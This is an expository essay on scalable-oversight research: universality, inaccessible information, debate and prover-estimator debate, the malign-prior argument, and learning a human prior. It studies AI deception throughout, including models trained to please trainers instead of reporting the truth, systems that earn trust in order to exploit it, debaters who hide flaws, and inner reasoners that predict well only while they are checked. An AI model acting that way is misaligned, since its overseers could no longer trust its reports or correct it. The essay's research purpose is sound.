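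Christiano agrees that he can't rely on perfect imitation. His plan is to have a more capable overseer examine how the model reaches its answers, and to look for situations where the model is especially likely to behave badly. The overseer is the amplified team, so the gap between it and the model in training should stay small. Corrigibility can't replace these checks, because a model has to learn it through the same imperfect training. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either part of the plan proved impossible.

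## Whether amplified judgement can know what a trained model knows

Christiano wants an amplified team to examine how a model reaches its answers, and this works only if the team can find out what the model has learned. Suppose the reservoir model has processed every gauge reading in the valley, and a faint pattern in those readings shows that water is seeping through the embankment. The engineer and her assistants would find a report that the embankment is dry inside just as plausible as a report of seepage, so training that rewards whichever report convinces them doesn't favour the true one.

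Barnes and Christiano argue in *Debate update* (2020) that when a model does harm because it is misaligned rather than incompetent, it can predict what its plan will lead to and that people won't like the result. An overseer who knew everything the model knew could predict the same thing and train the model not to make such plans.

### Universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to define an overseer of this kind. He compares a question-answering system A, such as HCH or a debate, with an arbitrary computation C, such as a trained neural network. A is universal if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple C. He calls his version "ascription universality" to mark it as preliminary, because it depends on ascribing beliefs to programs.

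We can find out what A believes by asking it a question and taking the answer as its belief. C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it based on what it does. If a chess program gives up a knight, we can assume it is trying to win and work out what it must expect to happen next. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would probably have output 0 had that number not been prime, we can say it believes the number is prime. Different methods may ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and A has to be better informed than C under every reasonable method.

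One commenter objected that inferring beliefs from outputs has the same problem as inferring preferences from them, because both require someone to specify assumptions about irrationality by hand. Christiano's definition avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need the one correct account of what C believes. Absurd accounts do no harm, since it is easy to be better informed than an absurd set of beliefs. But he gives no exact test for which methods are reasonable, only the guideline that the method shouldn't do the hard thinking itself.

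"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because even a true fact can push some estimates the wrong way. The walker who saw a clear sky at dawn lowered her probability of rain from 0.6 to one third, and on some of those days it rained. Christiano instead asks whose estimate a third party would trust. A *epistemically dominates* C, from the point of view of someone with expectations E, if

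E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about what A and C believe. E_A[X] is A's own estimate of X. The equation means that whatever the third party learns about the two sets of beliefs, they still expect X to be about what A says it is.

Let X be 1 if the embankment is seeping and 0 if it isn't. The designers know that half of all embankments of this age seep. The model's estimate is always 0.9 or 0.1, and the designers have good evidence that nine in ten of the embankments it puts at 0.9 do seep. The engineer's team hasn't noticed the pattern and always estimates 0.5. Before the designers learn the model's estimate, both sides of the equation are 0.5. Once they learn it is 0.9, the left side becomes 0.9 and the right side stays at 0.5, so the team does not dominate the model. If the team finds the pattern and its estimates match the model's, the two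 sides are equal again.

How the team could find the pattern depends on how the model works. In Christiano's most favourable case, the model draws short chains of deductions from a few rules, and HCH can see the training data. The copies can then follow the deductions and check how well the rules explain the records. Suppose they give a rule about seepage a prior probability of 1 in 100. If the rule is true, the observed outcome at each of 20 embankments had a probability of 0.9, and otherwise it had a probability of 0.5. The evidence favours the rule by (0.9/0.5)^20, or about 127,000 to 1, so the rule's probability rises above 0.999. The copies can now accept the rule on the same grounds on which the model learned it, and apply it to this embankment themselves.

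No fixed overseer can dominate every possible program, so the overseer A may grow with the program C. Christiano hopes that, for some modest constant k, HCH with a budget of kN would dominate anything HCH could simulate with a budget of N. He distinguishes ideal overseers from practical ones, which would need tools for looking inside the model. He doubts that any of the practical versions he lists would be universal without further ideas.

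### Universal from whose point of view

Domination depends on who is judging it. If the designer knows that one gate sticks in cold weather and the engineer doesn't, HCH built from the engineer isn't universal from the designer's perspective, however large the tree is. Christiano accepts this. It limits designers to conclusions such as "we believe this system serves its users well", which users with different beliefs may dispute.

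He also accepts that the designers' trust in A could be misplaced. If C forms a plan to trick A, universality implies only that the designers don't expect the plan to work. He thinks this is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when they have reason to expect something bad, and universality would remove that reason. A program could still fool A by luck. If somebody searches through a million programs for one that fools A, the guarantee has to cover the search as well as the program it finds.

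Each copy can be limited to short, simple messages as a defence against corrupting ones, but then she can't use everything the designers know, so HCH can't be universal from their point of view. Christiano suggests judging the restricted tree from a similarly restricted point of view. He compares this to learning that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to behave well. That is mildly reassuring, but the AI might still cause an accident that any chemist could have foreseen. A reader of the essay saw no reason to trust the restricted view, and Christiano agreed that the definition was deficient here and expected to replace it.

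### Reasoning that works for no visible reason

A program found by searching for whatever predicts well may not use rules people recognise. If it simulates a room atom by atom, the simulation contains facts about the people there, but to learn any facts about one of them, Alice, the copies first need a hypothesis about which atoms make her up. Christiano calls this a bridging hypothesis. He hopes that finding one takes little more work than finding the program did.

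His hardest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. The program chooses the table that scores highest on a mathematical measure while satisfying certain constraints, and one entry is the forecast. Every other entry can also be read as a belief about the world, such as the chance that two particular facts are both true, but nobody has supplied that interpretation. An overseer can easily learn that the forecasts are reliable. To dominate the program, it also has to work out what the other entries refer to and whether to believe them.

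Christiano hopes that the correct reading would be simpler than the wrong ones, because it would explain both why the table obeys those constraints and why the forecasts come true, while a wrong reading would need a separate explanation for each. He calls the discussion speculative, and says he is much more worried about opaque programs that "just work" than about agents that design better agents, because the overseer can at least learn why an agent trusts the one it designed.

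### The Ramanujan case

Alex Zhu gives a human example of such reasoning in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920, left nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. Ramanujan said that some came to him in visions. If HCH is universal, it should dominate a theorem-proving AI that reasons as he did. Zhu grants that people can check Ramanujan's results by breaking them into steps, but doubts that the same method could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

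One of Ramanujan's problems shows the difference. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The problem is to find n and x when n is between 50 and 500. The two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, or (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1. This is a Pell equation, and each solution leads to the next: (n, x) = (1, 1), (8, 6), (49, 35) and (288, 204). The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Every step is short enough for one copy to check. But when a friend asked Ramanujan how he had solved it, he said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, a nested fraction that in this case gives all the solutions at once.

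A later reply to Zhu argues that such stories are exaggerated. An experienced mathematician might see the Pell equation within a minute, and the link from there to continued fractions is standard. The mathematician Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. On this view, anything that could imitate today's best mathematicians could also imitate Ramanujan. But this doesn't help HCH much, because the quick recognition comes from hundreds or thousands of hours with one kind of problem, and a copy of the engineer has only a day or two.

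Another reader of Zhu's essay guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover, learning how and why it succeeds, and then reason the same way. He thought this plausible but questioned how long it would take. Suppose the prover has 1,000 hours and k is 10, so that HCH has 10,000 hours. If the work of understanding a program grows with the square of its size, HCH needs about a million hours. The copies might first have to invent a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved claims in order to see what the program was approximating. Another comment proposes having HCH reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. This would keep the overseer from approving what it doesn't understand, but HCH would also have to reject someone like Ramanujan.

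HCH could also trust the intuitions because of their record, without understanding them. If 3,900 claims have come out true, the copies can reasonably believe the next one. This works for the kinds of claims that somebody will eventually check. But the intuitions may also imply things that nobody can check, and the record supports the hypothesis that they are reliable no better than the hypothesis that they are reliable only on claims people can check. If the first hypothesis was twice as probable as the second at the start, it is still twice as probable after 3,900 successes, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the intuitions are unreliable where people need them. The second hypothesis seems far-fetched for a mathematician, but less so for a system that gives true answers to win trust and plans to exploit that trust later. An overseer that dominated such a system would have to know about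 the plan.

### Inaccessible information

Christiano calls facts of this kind **inaccessible information**. A fact is accessible if trainers can check it at least once during training, or if the simplest model that predicts something they can check also outputs that fact. For example, a model trained to forecast the reservoir's level an hour and a day ahead may also forecast it a month ahead, if it has in effect learned the physics. Christiano considers even that kind of transfer uncertain. Everything else is inaccessible. People can check what Alice will say but not what she is thinking, and they can check what a bank statement shows more easily than who really controls the account.

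In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. Because the training only compares predicted positions with observed ones, it doesn't reward the network for explaining what keeps the planets in their orbits, even if the network has come to represent something like an explanation.

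The obvious remedy is to train the model to give such an account as well, by rewarding plausible and consistent answers, but two very different policies would earn those rewards. One puts what the model has learned into words, and the other gives whichever answer it predicts the trainers will like best. Suppose the trainers rate 1,000 reports on the clay inside the embankment, and the truth seems odd to them in 50 cases. The honest policy gets 950 good ratings and the pleasing policy gets 1,000.

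The pleasing policy may also be easier to learn. Trainers can observe their own reactions, so a capable model can already predict them. The honest policy needs extra machinery to turn an internal representation of wet clay into an English sentence. However, pleasing the trainers takes more computation each time, because the model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. Training could in principle favour whichever policy needs less computation. But the preference for simple models is a large part of why machine learning works, and giving it up would probably make the model worse at everything else.

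Inaccessible facts are important, and people who judge an AI's plans only by what they can check would miss them. Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. The company would let its software decay, lose its customers' goodwill and antagonize its regulators, because the tests measure none of these. But a system whose goal is measurable, such as the balance of an account in fifty years, can use everything it has learned, including what it could never report, because it doesn't need to convince anyone that its plans are good. To serve people, an AI needs access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, while a dangerous system needs access only to some goal that rewards gaining influence, as almost any long-term goal does.

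Christiano didn't think it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution, because sooner or later a model trained in the ordinary way would have knowledge that amplification never produces, and a model distilled from the amplified team would lack that knowledge. He still regarded iterated amplification, his own programme, as the best concrete strategy available, and he thought every other approach faced the same difficulty.

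### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Some of what a model knows can be supported by an argument that people could follow step by step, given enough time. Barnes and Christiano hoped that debate could bring out all of this knowledge, even when the full argument was far too long to read, because the debaters would direct the judge to the step they disputed. They changed their minds after running experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

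They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test is correct. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but she can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof of the test must contain a mistake, though he can't say where.

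A judge could probably learn to distrust this particular trick. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable difference between the dishonest arguments and honest ones, which were also long and could also fail because of one bad step. Their general recipe for such dishonest arguments is to keep resting the conclusion on sub-claims that have about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is false. In a version that uses formal logic, two rounds produce four statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each round doubles the number of statements, so ten rounds produce 1,024, still with only one false.

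Suppose an argument splits into ten sub-claims at each of four levels, so that it rests on 10,000 small claims, and exactly one of them is false. The honest debater can say only that each claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the false one. A judge who checks 100 claims at random will find nothing wrong 99 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent if the argument were sound. If she initially thought the argument was as likely to be sound as not, a clean check raises her confidence that it is sound from 50 per cent to about 50.25 per cent. She would have to check 9,500 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the false one.

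Now suppose the argument fails only if at least 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are false. If it fails, the chance that 100 random checks find no false claims is below one in 30,000. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument that is short enough to search, or one that holds up unless it has many flaws. The much stronger complexity results for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. With realistic debaters, debate can establish only what a debater could have written out in full for the judge's checker to go through.

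Barnes explains in the same discussion that IDA has an equivalent problem, which arises when a question is split into parts and the model can't answer some of them. A tree that reaches a wrong conclusion this way may look just like one that reaches a right conclusion, and nobody can tell them apart without going through the whole tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists have since looked for rules under which an honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful opponent. But these protocols require a debater to write out the complete argument, so they lose the advantage of looking at only a small part of it.

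*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into sub-claims and gives the two sides different jobs. A prover, Alice, splits her claim. An estimator, Bob, says how probable he thinks the sub-claims are, including how they depend on one another. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat the process with that sub-claim. In each round, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the discrepancy between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the one his new probabilities imply. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities in this comparison.

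Suppose Alice's conclusion holds only if all ten of its sub-claims are true, but one is false and neither side knows which. Bob answers that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. On his answer, the conclusion is certainly false, though each sub-claim has a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice says that 0.9 is too low for some sub-claim and a person checks it, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the false sub-claim.

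A dishonest Bob could give the same answer when all ten sub-claims are true. Alice then gains 0.1 whichever sub-claim she picks, so honesty still has a small advantage. After four levels of splitting, Bob can reject a sound argument while being wrong by only 1 in 10,000 about each of the smallest claims. Training would need thousands of debates to detect the difference.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim from its correct answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all twelve of its sub-claims has ρ = 12. Suppose instead that the conclusion is "most of these twelve studies found that the drug works", and eight of them did. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. With three levels of splitting, the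 number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly with ρ³, which is 64 for ρ = 4 and 1,728 for ρ = 12.

The paper's main theorem shows that if Alice can correctly answer every sub-question in a stable argument, honesty guarantees her a minimum average payoff against any Bob, however powerful. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs not much more computation than she does and keeps her average payoff roughly proportional to how often her answers are right. So if nearly all the questions have suitable arguments, and training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice answers nearly all the questions correctly. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, which makes it less useful but doesn't reward lying.

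The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it. Three new authors found the mistake and replaced the conditional probabilities with the overall probability of each sub-claim.

The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it to build him. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims that is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few pieces at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

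In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain summary of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving adds that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If she is a stronger model, she may be able to steer the debate through arguments he can't defend against. This is a milder form of the universality requirement. Designers can't give the engineer everything a model has learned, but they can make Alice and Bob copies of the same model.

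Another commenter asked what happens if people are biased, for instance if they always judge pleasant claims to be probable. Irving called this a big issue. If the judgements at the bottom of the tree are systematically wrong, working through the entire tree would also give a wrong answer, and a quicker route to the same answer may be no better.

Barnes admired the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem, because it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started with. The difficulty was getting a judge to accept honest arguments; she had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. For example, a single bad step would ruin either the long proof that a primality test works or the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors. A mathematician would quickly spot a false lemma in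 the proof, but nobody could find the false step in the RSA-2048 argument. Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes arguments by whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Prover-estimator debate's test of stability is based only on how much the conclusion depends on each piece, so it treats both arguments as unstable.

### What decomposition can reach

On present evidence, splitting questions up lets people reliably reach conclusions whose supporting argument is short enough to check in full. In theory it also works for longer arguments that draw on plenty of separate evidence, provided that the model can answer each part. Nobody has shown that most of what people want to know has an argument like that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating mathematics separately, with debaters writing proofs that a computer can check and using debate only for looser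 claims. That would deal with some fragile arguments, but not those that can't be formally proved, such as the case for a flood plan that needs forty things to go right.

Decomposing questions isn't known to recover what a model has learned from patterns in data, unless those patterns follow rules that people can reconstruct. Human experts also have a lot of this kind of knowledge. Barnes and Christiano think an expert is justified in being 90 per cent confident in many more cases than those where she could write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify.

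An amplified engineer may therefore have no good way to learn that the embankment is seeping, even though the model's forecasts depend on the seepage. If the machine acts on her amplified beliefs, it has to ignore the seepage, and if it acts on its own beliefs, she cannot check them. Barnes and Christiano expect many important decisions to be like this. They suggest looking for reasons to trust what a model learns from its data in the first place, which means paying attention to the prior it learns with.

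## Learning the human prior, and what would make a prior the right one

To pay attention to the prior a model learns with, designers need some idea of what a good one would be. People who speak of "the true prior" may mean the prior that matches the world, the one a simplicity rule picks out, or the endorsed prior, which humans would accept on reflection.

The prior that best matches the actual world gives probability 1 to whatever is going to happen. A machine with this prior could correctly predict whether the embankment will hold without any gauge readings. But nobody can pick out this prior without already knowing what will happen. Designers can't find it by testing either, because the two rules about the embankment, one with the condition that the water stays below the footing and one without it, fit every past flood equally well.

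### A prior fixed by simplicity

The Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, prefers one rule to another without knowing the answers, and it comes with a guarantee. Let P be this prior and Q any rival that a computer can calculate. There is then a number c, greater than 0, such that

P(x) ≥ c × Q(x)

for every possible record of observations x. If c is 1/1,000, P never gives the observed record less than a thousandth of the probability that Q gives it, however long the record is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that, with enough observations from a source that a program could describe, the Solomonoff prior leads to accurate predictions.

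The guarantee limits the total error but not when the error comes. Suppose Q predicts every observation with certainty and is always right. P can do the same for thirty years and then, on one night, give a probability of only 0.001 to what actually happens. That is all the error the guarantee allows, so the guarantee still holds, even if that was the night of the flood and the engineer needed the prediction.

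Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of language a big open question with no answer in sight. Defenders of the Solomonoff prior reply that versions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that no computer can calculate the prior exactly by saying that computable functions can approximate it better and better, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they can't use both replies, because if they rely on convergence, they have to accept that the prior is essentially uncomputable and so can't guide a scientist or a machine.

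### Agents inside the prior

Christiano has a stranger objection, which is that the Solomonoff prior is "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The prior covers every program, including short ones that simulate whole universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out that people in other universes make important decisions using the Solomonoff prior, and they want to influence those decisions.
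3. They simulate these people and write correct predictions of what the people will observe in some spot in their own universe that a short program can read.
4. The program that reads this spot predicts well, so it keeps its weight as evidence comes in.
5. When an important decision arrives, the inhabitants change the prediction to suit themselves.

The shortest description of our observations might take such a detour through another universe. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command to run it. The betrayal in the last step doesn't make the description of our observations longer, because it follows from what the other universe's inhabitants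 want and nobody has to specify it.

A direct description of our observations has to specify the laws of physics and then locate the observer. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why locating the observer may take a lot of program length. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer somewhere in the world. Nothing in the prior rules out data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a program has to use some of its length to specify that the data come from a robot or a brain. The simulators care only about people who make decisions, so their program needs no extra length for most of that information.

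Xu guesses that the inhabitants care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they could try to influence, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those multiplies their weight there by between 10⁹ and 10¹². Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so this gain is worth 30 to 40 bits. But he also estimates that specifying their universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, which is at least 80 bits. Even in the most favourable case, then, the detour has a net penalty of about 40 bits, a factor of roughly a trillion. The inhabitants would have to make up the difference in other ways, such as by knowing better than a random program which laws of physics are likely. Xu points out that our observations would take about a million bytes to specify, which leaves plenty of room for such savings but doesn't establish how large they are.

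Replying to a critic in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano argues that the simulators have an advantage in where their output appears. A rule that reads out what one particular camera sees is a special case of a rule whose output some civilisation could control, and he thinks the controllable ones are far more numerous. The critic answers that the simulators don't know which spot in their universe the program reads, so however clever they are, their guesses can be no better than the true odds.

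Wyeth used to reject the argument and now thinks it contains no obvious logical flaw, but he lists many conditions that must hold. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care very much about universes they will never visit, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Their hypothesis should also become less probable each time an important moment passes without interference. Wei Dai had suggested that the simulators could avoid this by stopping each simulation after interfering and starting a new one from the history without interference. Wyeth still expects people to learn eventually that nobody will interfere, though perhaps only after many years of worry. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

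The worry doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. In David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humans must decide whether to fight some aliens or give in to them. They ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president would approve of each choice ten years later. An ordinary calculation would predict approval for fighting. But the oracle calculates that simulations of such moments outnumber real ones, and that the most likely simulators would favour the aliens and show it an approving president only if the humans gave in. It therefore predicts that the president would approve of giving in.

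Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability when what mattered was expected value. Suppose the oracle puts the chance that the humans are in a simulation at 0.9, and that giving in gains 1 unit of value in a simulation but loses 1,000 in the real world, where whole planets are at stake. The expected value of giving in is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99.1, so the humans should fight even if the oracle is right about the odds. He doubts that any of this will matter in the near future.

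A review of Xu's essay identifies three conditions that make a machine vulnerable: it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own inputs rather than the world, and it reasons well enough to work out what simulators might want. The reviewer thinks a reliable defence has to change the second condition, because any capable learner needs the first and it would be rash to count on a powerful machine lacking the third. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar point about trained predictors, where much depends on how a model represents the "cameras" that supply its data. If the model is very unsure how they work, it may take seriously the hypothesis that somebody is simulating them.

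### The prior inside a neural network

In 2020 Christiano made the more practical claim that the prior implicit in a neural network's design and training is also bad. Training may favour functions that have small weights, are easy to reach by gradual adjustment, or still work when parts of the network are switched off at random. None of these is a reason a person would give for believing something, and the result can be far from what a sensible human would believe after studying D.

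*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains Christiano's two reasons for thinking this is a safety problem and not just a need for more data. First, it may be easier to train a network to please its trainers than to report information they can't check. Second, a network may learn, inside itself, a better prior than the one it started with. Someone who knew nothing about the world could still reason that she exists and that her choices matter, which rules out most of the programs a universal prior includes. A network that contained such a reasoner might predict better than one that didn't, just as Xu's awkward language works best with Python inside it. If the inner reasoner had its own goals, it might predict well only while people could check its predictions.

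Some kinds of network may avoid this. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's view that networks which never use the same weight twice are probably benign, because each step of computation needs its own parameters, so a long chain of hidden reasoning would need very many. Language models reuse their weights at every position in a text. Xu discusses a more general remedy, the speed prior, which also penalises programs for running slowly. He notes Hubinger's objection that a fast program may get its speed by searching for and running something slower to find, and that this search could cause the problem.

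Christiano would rather give the outer system a prior so good, by the standards of the endorsed prior, that nothing inside that system could do better. People therefore have to supply the right prior, even though no person can read a billion training cases.

### Christiano's proposal

Learning the prior needs no network when D and D* are both small, because a person can read all of D, learn from it, and predict each case in D* herself. If D* is too large for that, she can predict a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate her on the remaining cases. The network then only has to generalise from some members of D* to others of the same kind, since she has already made the harder step from D to D*.

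The proposal is for the case where D is also too large to read. It puts the lessons of D into a text, Z, of perhaps a few pages, which might contain some forecasting methods, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The method has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for Z are. They also take a candidate as true and judge how probable each label y is for a single case x. Networks learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
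2. A search looks for the candidate with the highest score.
3. As the search moves on to new candidates, people judge some of those as well, so that the networks keep learning from the kinds of text they have to score.
4. People use the winner, Z*, to label a random sample of D*, and another network learns to imitate them on the rest.

The score in the second step is

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

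where the sum runs over all the labelled cases in D. This is the updating rule from the umbrella example written with logarithms. The probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to each label in turn, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. It works because a person who has accepted Z can consider every case separately. Whatever one case could teach her about another has to be in Z already.

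This scheme doesn't require anyone to know what they would believe after reading a billion cases. A person supplies the prior and judges what the evidence means, and the machine does the very large sum. Training rewards the network that predicts her judgements for matching what she would say given Z, whether or not she would be right, so the network gains nothing by adding knowledge of its own. Facts about the world can improve the score only by appearing in Z, where people can see them.

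Choosing the single best Z differs from holding a range of beliefs. Christiano wants Z to be able to express uncertainty, for example that a quantity lies between 2 and 3. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls the descriptions of the scheme ambiguous on this point and treats Z* as the single most probable candidate, which is enough for simple cases.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, illustrates it with dog breeds. The people labelling the pictures know about dogs but don't know what a husky is. In D, every husky stands on snow, while in D* some are on grass. A network trained directly on D may learn to label a picture "husky" if its lower half is white.

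Consider two candidates for Z. "Judge by the animal's shape" has a prior of 0.01 and gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. "Judge by the snow" has a prior of 0.0001, since people know that breeds don't depend on the ground, but it gives each correct label 0.95. It might fit better because snow is easy to see even when the dog is half hidden. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Pictures in D | Score for shape | Score for snow | Winner |
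|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4.6 − 2.1 = −6.7 | −9.2 − 1.0 = −10.2 | Shape |
| 85 | −13.56 | −13.57 | Shape, barely |
| 200 | −4.6 − 21.1 = −25.7 | −9.2 − 10.3 = −19.5 | Snow |

After 20 pictures, shape is about 34 times as probable as snow. But shape's advantage from the prior is fixed, and each picture shifts the odds slightly towards snow. By 200 pictures, snow is about 500 times as probable as shape. To prevent that, people would have had to give snow a prior below one in five million. With a billion pictures, no prior that anyone would think of writing down would be low enough.

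A human prior therefore protects against the wrong rule only when the rules fit the data about equally well. In Barnes's version they fit exactly equally, so the prior decides between them however many pictures there are. The two rules about the embankment also fit equally well. If a bad rule fits D better than a good one, the scheme will choose it, as would any good Bayesian considering only those two rules.

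But the winning rule is now written down, so someone who reads "judge by the snow" will see what has gone wrong before anyone applies it to D*. A network that had learned the same rule directly would show no sign of it until it was given a picture of a husky on grass. The reader can ask for pictures taken in summer or suggest another candidate, such as "Judge by the animal's shape; in this collection, huskies are nearly always on snow." If people gave that candidate a prior of 0.005 and it gave each correct label a probability of 0.96, it would score −13.5 on the 200 pictures and beat the other two. It uses the snow to explain D, but it also tells the person labelling D* that the snow was a fact about the old collection and not about huskies.

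### When Z is too long to read

If Z is only a few pages of advice, people using it can predict no better than anyone with good advice, and perhaps not as well as someone who has spent years practising on D. To do better, Christiano lets Z grow into something like a library and uses amplification or debate to produce the judgements that a person can no longer make alone. For example, two models might debate what to predict about a case if everything in Z is true, each citing the few passages that support its side. The judge reads only those passages.

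*Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to a person answering questions with a few hours to look things up in Wikipedia. Her answers would be much better than her unaided ones, but they would still reflect her way of judging evidence.

The text Z might be trillions of words long, so Christiano suggests having a model produce whichever part somebody asks for instead of storing it all. He prefers to arrange Z as a tree, in which each complicated idea leads to slightly simpler ones until the ideas are simple enough for a person to read. If every idea leads to ten others, twelve steps are enough to reach any of a trillion ideas. The search would then adjust a compact code from which the model generates the tree, and iterated amplification would train the model.

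At the reservoir, Z might include a passage about a faint pattern in gauge readings that tends to appear before embankments leak. The passage would be included because it makes sense of thousands of old records. An amplified engineer could cite it when assessing tonight's readings, even though she had never seen those records. Without something like Z, her assistants would have to go through the records again for every question that depended on them. This is why Christiano thought the approach might deal with inaccessible information, which he considered one of the largest remaining obstacles to amplification and debate. He was excited about it but said his essay came nowhere near a convincing argument that it could work. Barnes said on a podcast the following year that she didn't think they had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", only a promising direction.

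### Objections and replies

If searching for Z* is much harder than ordinary training, developers will use ordinary training instead. Christiano conceded that it looked harder, since finding a good text may be harder than fitting a network, and the scheme has to train the networks that judge Z at the same time. He suggested having people propose candidates and changes to them, then training a model to do the same. He saw this as a concrete engineering problem, a kind he was fairly optimistic about, unless it turned out to be impossible.

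Others doubt that people can supply sensible priors at all. Most of us have no idea what probability to give even a simple scientific claim before seeing the data. One reply is that we have nothing better to use than an amplified human's best prior. If amplified humans decided that a network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it. This is a reasonable definition of the goal, but it doesn't help the person who has to assign a probability to a library.

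*Notes on Learning the Prior* examines this difficulty in detail. If Prior(Z) is the probability that everything in Z is true, a single statement that is certainly false makes it zero, and a thousand independent statements that are each 99 per cent certain give a probability of only about 1 in 23,000. The search only needs to compare candidates, so low probabilities are not a problem in themselves. Prior(Z) is hard to judge because the statements depend on one another, and no one can keep all of Z in mind to see how.

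People can't always calculate the probability of a whole set of statements by judging a few at a time, though it would help if they could. For example, one set of claims about the roll of a four-sided die is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3", and another is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each claim has a probability of 1/2, and any two claims from the same set are both true with a probability of 1/4. But the claims in the first set can't all be true, while those in the second are all true whenever the roll is 1. A judge who looks only at single claims and pairs can't tell the two sets apart, so a dishonest debater could use the pairs to argue that an impossible Z is fairly likely.

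Geoffrey Irving, working with Shah and Hubinger, considered whether it would be enough to assume that each statement depends directly on only a few others. He thinks it wouldn't, because a language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small changes, and each sentence in the series is closely related to many neighbours. He still hopes researchers can learn where judgements based on small groups of statements go wrong, and leave a suitable margin for error.

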